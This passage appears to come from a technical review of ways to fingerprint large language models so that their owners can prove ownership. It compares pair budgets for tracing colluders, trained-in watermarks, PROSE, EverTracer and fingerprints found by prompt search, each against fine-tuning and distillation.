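$$M\ge 4K(2K)^K\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

With 100 recipients and a 1% failure rate, defending against two colluders requires about 1,270 pairs in total, with 317 in each copy. Defending against three requires about 25,700, with 4,300 in each copy. Defending against four requires about 649,000, with 81,000 in each copy, more than three times the largest set that Nasery and colleagues inserted.

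The proof also covers colluders who deliberately give some extra fingerprint responses. This can help a group of three or more colluders, because each extra response may also raise the counts of innocent recipients.

The formula gives a number of pairs that is certain to be enough, so fewer may also work. In Nasery and colleagues' simulation, the owner needed about 500 pairs per model. But the proof assumes the model forgets no pairs. If only 77% of pairs survive later training, the owner needs to start with at least 30% more.

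Better ways of assigning the pairs might also help. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which traces leaked models in a different setting, uses Tardos codes, which distribute marks so that the owner can trace colluders. The length of a Tardos code grows in proportion to $c^2\log(N/\varepsilon)$ for $c$ colluders and a false-accusation rate of $\varepsilon$. Going from two colluders to four makes the code four times as long, but multiplies the number from Nasery and colleagues' formula by 512. An owner who adapted these codes to fingerprint pairs would still have to allow for forgotten pairs. *ZK-Trace* criticises an earlier scheme, DeepMarks, for assuming that the owner can read every mark exactly.

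Russinovich and colleagues propose a simpler design in which every two copies share at least two fingerprints. There are $N(N-1)/2$ ways to choose two copies out of $N$, so the owner needs at least $N(N-1)$ fingerprints. For 100 copies, that means 9,900 in total and 198 in each copy.

This minimum leaves no spare pairs. If each shared pair has an independent 77% chance of surviving, both survive only 59% of the time. The minimum also does not stop three colluders who answer only when all their copies agree, because the three copies may have no pair in common. Giving every group of three copies its own two pairs would take 323,400 pairs in total, or 9,702 per copy.

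### Budgets for different purposes

The table brings these requirements together. It assumes that pairs survive independently, so its numbers are minimums for an owner whose pairs might fail together. The figures for collusion also assume that no pairs are forgotten.

| Purpose | Conditions | Pairs in each model |
|---|---|---|
| A private hint that a model deserves a closer look | One sensible response | 1 |
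| Proof whenever the pair happens to survive | One response of several random tokens | 1 |
| One public dispute | Fixed list of phrases, two matches required, 40% of pairs survive | 10 |
| One public dispute | Sensible responses, 77% of pairs survive | 10 with ten candidates per response, 40 with three |
| Five public disputes | A new set of ten each time | 50 |
| Fifty tests | 20 new keys each time | 1,000 |
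| Tracing a leak among 100 recipients | No collusion, ten separate pairs per recipient | 10 |
| Tracing a leak among 100 recipients | Two colluders | 198 (Russinovich and colleagues) or 317 (Nasery and colleagues) |
| Tracing a leak among 100 recipients | Three colluders, Nasery and colleagues' formula | about 4,300 |

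## Do fingerprints that avoid fixed pairs escape the limit?

Fingerprints that avoid fixed pairs escape the limit only partly. A fingerprint doesn't need memorised answers if it slightly changes how the model words many answers, or if it relies on a trait the model already has. Fine-tuning may then weaken the signal but leave ownership provable, because the owner can compensate by asking more questions. These fingerprints are therefore limited more by how many queries the owner can send than by how many pairs survive. They also have other drawbacks. Depending on the method, the model may give worse answers on one subject, the owner may need the model's token probabilities, or there may be weaker evidence that anyone put the mark there on purpose.

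### A bias in every French answer

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* replaces the list of secret prompts with a whole subject or language, and uses French as its main example. The fingerprinted model gives ordinary answers to French questions but favours certain tokens.

The method adapts a text watermark. At each step, a secret number and the previous token determine a random quarter of the vocabulary to label "green", and the rest is "red". The watermark adds 4 to the score of every green token, which multiplies their combined odds by $e^4$, or about 55, so a combined probability of 25% becomes 95%. The watermark has little effect where the model was almost certain of a red token, so it works best on subjects that allow many wordings.

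Someone who copies the model could easily remove a watermark that was only in the software that picks tokens, so the owner trains the watermark into the weights. On French text, the model learns to match the probabilities of a watermarked copy of the original model. On other text, a second loss keeps its probabilities close to the original's.

To check a suspect model, the owner asks it ordinary French questions, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens. If a share $\hat g$ of $n$ tokens is green, the score is

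$$Z = \frac{\hat g - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}},$$

leaving out a small correction for repeated contexts. For an unrelated model, this score follows a standard normal distribution. The p-value is the chance that such a model would score at least as high, and the researchers require it to be below 1 in 1,000, which means a score above 3.09. If the mark raises the green share by $b$, the owner needs about $1.8/b^2$ tokens to reach that score. An excess of five percentage points takes about 720 tokens, or four answers of 200 tokens each. An excess of one point takes about 90 answers. With 1,000 answers, the owner could detect an excess of only 0.3 points.

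This is why the mark can survive damage that would erase a pair. The researchers fingerprinted three models and fine-tuned each in eight ways, using LoRA or full training on Alpaca, Dolly, mathematics problems or French conversations. With 1,000 queries, they detected the mark in every verification run on all 24 models. Xu and colleagues' eight-pair fingerprint passed every run on only one of the 24. For Llama 3.1 8B, 100 queries were enough even after full training on French conversations.

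A mark confined to French also survived ordinary fine-tuning better than one applied to all the model's output, probably because training on English text directly trains the model to stop favouring green tokens in English but affects its French only indirectly.

Inserting the mark took about 82 million training tokens, 115 times as many as the eight-pair fingerprint, but cost only about $6. The damage to the model's French is more serious. GPT-5 mini rated the French answers of the original Llama 3.1 8B at 6.9 out of 10 and those of the fingerprinted version at 4.8, although accuracy on a French benchmark barely changed. A weaker watermark does less damage but takes more queries to detect.

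### A habitual way of ending an answer

*The Shape of Ownership* introduces PROSE, which trains a model to end its answers on one subject with sentences that have a particular structure of meaning. One structure for mathematics covers both "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added". The owner chooses four such structures and trains the model on 500 mathematical answers that use them, mixed with 500 ordinary examples. To verify a copy, the owner asks it 100 new mathematics questions. At least 22 of the answers must end with a sentence that has one of the four structures, as judged by a language model.

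The researchers compared PROSE with five other fingerprints on Qwen2.5-3B, using LoRA both to insert the fingerprints and to train the model afterwards. The table shows the number of matches after fine-tuning on each dataset, except for the watermark, where it shows the p-value.

| Fingerprint (*The Shape of Ownership*) | Inserted | Needed to pass | Alpaca | OpenMathInstruct | Dolly | WildChat (French) |
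|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 8 pairs | 1 of 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain & Hash | 10 pairs | 2 of 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Nasery and colleagues | 1,024 pairs | 401 of 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *CTCC* | 461 trigger conversations | 22 of 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Watermark on mathematics | 500 mathematics examples | p below 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 0.00096 | 0.0019 |
| PROSE | 500 mathematics answers | 22 of 100 | 99 | 87 | 98 | 99 |

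PROSE passed easily, even after training on mathematics. *CTCC* also passed easily, although it uses a trigger, a relation between turns of a conversation. Both methods use hundreds of varied examples to teach one general behaviour. None of the 1,024 separate pairs still matched, though their test required long responses to match exactly. This supports the earlier suspicion that a broad rule lasts longer than an exact pair, and suggests that a fingerprint doesn't have to avoid triggers to last.

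The comparison is fairly lenient. It covers one small model with one run per dataset, and the learning rate for later training was a fifth of the rate used for insertion.

PROSE has a clearer advantage against distillation, in which a copier trains a new model on the old one's answers. The copier never sends the secret keys, so the new model has no chance to learn the pairs. With PROSE, a new model trained on 1,000 answers, only 50 of them to mathematics questions, still produced 57 matches out of 100. A model trained without mathematics questions produced none. The other five fingerprints failed at every proportion of mathematics questions tested.

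False claims are harder to rule out, because an unrelated model might use the same sentence structure anyway. None of three unmarked models matched on mathematics, but on medical questions they matched between 6 and 10 times out of 100. The formula behind the threshold of 22 would give 35 for medicine, which the fine-tuned medical versions of PROSE would still pass, with scores of at least 87. But an unrelated model that habitually ends its answers this way could match on nearly every query, and sending more queries wouldn't reveal that the match was a coincidence. The green tokens don't have this problem, because they are chosen at random using a secret number.

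### Remembering ordinary texts

*EverTracer* tests whether a suspect model remembers a set of ordinary texts, such as news articles, without asking it to reproduce them. The owner fine-tunes the model on the texts before release. A model usually gives a text it has memorised a higher probability than it gives close variants of that text. The test therefore replaces 30% of the tokens several times and measures

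$$D_\theta(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \text{average of } \log p_\theta(x'),$$

where $x$ is the original text and $x'$ stands for its variants. Some texts have a high $D$ in any model, so the owner subtracts the value from a reference model trained on similar texts. A text counts as remembered if the result exceeds a threshold that only 5% of unseen texts reach.

The researchers varied the number of texts on Falcon 7B and measured the share it remembered before any later training.

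| Passes over the texts (*EverTracer*) | 100 texts | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 96% | 97.5% |

The size of the set made little difference to how well the model learned it. The fine-tuning tests used only 100 texts, so they can't show whether size affects forgetting. In those tests, four models still remembered between 15% and 98% of the texts, depending on the model, the texts and the later data. Even the worst result is useful evidence, because if each unseen text has an independent 5% chance of passing, an unrelated model would pass on at least 15 of 100 only about 1.4 times in 10,000.

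The method's main weakness is that the owner needs the probability of every token in a text they supply, which a host can refuse to provide. The result also depends heavily on the reference model. Without it, the share of texts detected in Llama 2 after training on Alpaca fell from 79% to 12%.

### Fingerprints found without changing the model

An owner who has already released a model without a fingerprint can still search for prompts that identify it. This search doesn't train the model to memorise anything, so it needs no insertion step and doesn't harm the model's performance.

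*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* presents one such method, LLMPrint. It starts with an instruction to output a random word and searches for a suffix that makes the model slightly prefer one of two randomly chosen tokens. The small gap between their probabilities makes the preference specific to that model. The search also keeps both tokens much more likely than any other, so later training is less likely to raise a third token to their level. The owner checks whether a suspect model has the same preferences by reading its token probabilities or sampling its output repeatedly.

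The researchers tested five base models and nearly 700 descendants, of which 463 had been trained further and 230 had been compressed to lower precision. They report high detection rates and almost no false positives. The descendants they missed had often lost much of their general ability.

Each prompt provides little evidence, because an unrelated model would agree with a random preference about half the time. If a copy kept 70% of the preferences, the owner would need about 60 prompts to expect a result that an unrelated model would reach once in 1,000 tests. At 60%, the owner would need about 240. These estimates assume that unrelated models agree only by chance.

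*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* uses multiple-choice questions instead. The method searches for added text that makes the owner's model switch to an answer it would otherwise be unlikely to give, then checks whether the suspect model makes the same switch. The owner needs to see only the letter of the suspect's answer. Across four model families, a randomly chosen copy outscored a randomly chosen unrelated model 98.6% of the time on average. But very strong changes to a prompt can push unrelated models towards the same answer, which limits how strong the owner can make them.

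Fine-tuning can still damage these fingerprints. *EverTracer* tested an older method of this kind, ProFLingo, which searches for prefixes that make a model answer common-sense questions wrongly. After further training, between 74% and 100% of its prompts still worked on Llama 2, and between 65% and 77% on Mistral. Randomly deleting 5% of the characters in the prompts cut the success rate on Llama 2 to 26%, so a host could easily disrupt the method.

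These methods can show that two models are related, but not which came first or who owns them. Anyone with the published weights, including the copier, can run the same search. Two models with a common ancestor might also match. The owner therefore needs evidence beyond a match, such as dated releases or training records, to support a claim of ownership.

### How far queries can replace pairs

More queries help only if some of the signal remains, and *The Shape of Ownership* shows how quickly the number of queries needed can grow. It tested a version of the watermark that used mathematics, which leaves less freedom in wording than French, and inserted it with LoRA and much smaller batches. This version was therefore weaker from the start than the French one.

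The score grows with the square root of the number of tokens. After training on Alpaca, 1,000 queries gave a score of 1.95, so the owner would need about 2,500 to reach 3.09. After training on mathematics, the score was 0.41, so the owner would need about 56,000. But a score that low is common for an unmarked model, so there may have been no signal left.

When the signal does survive, the owner can write new questions for every private check and never run out of keys. A public dispute is riskier because the owner would have to reveal the subject and the secret number to let others verify the result, and copiers could then train against the mark or block the subject. An owner with many fixed pairs can reveal a few and keep the rest secret.

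Putting several watermarks in one model would give its owner some spares, but even a few interfere with one another. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* trained Llama 3.2 1B to apply different watermarks after different special tokens. With one watermark, the test detected it in more than 95% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate. With four, the average detection rate fell to 50%, and the test for one watermark sometimes responded to another. Longer samples would improve detection, but fixed pairs are still the better choice for an owner who needs many separate secrets, since a model of this size can hold thousands of pairs.
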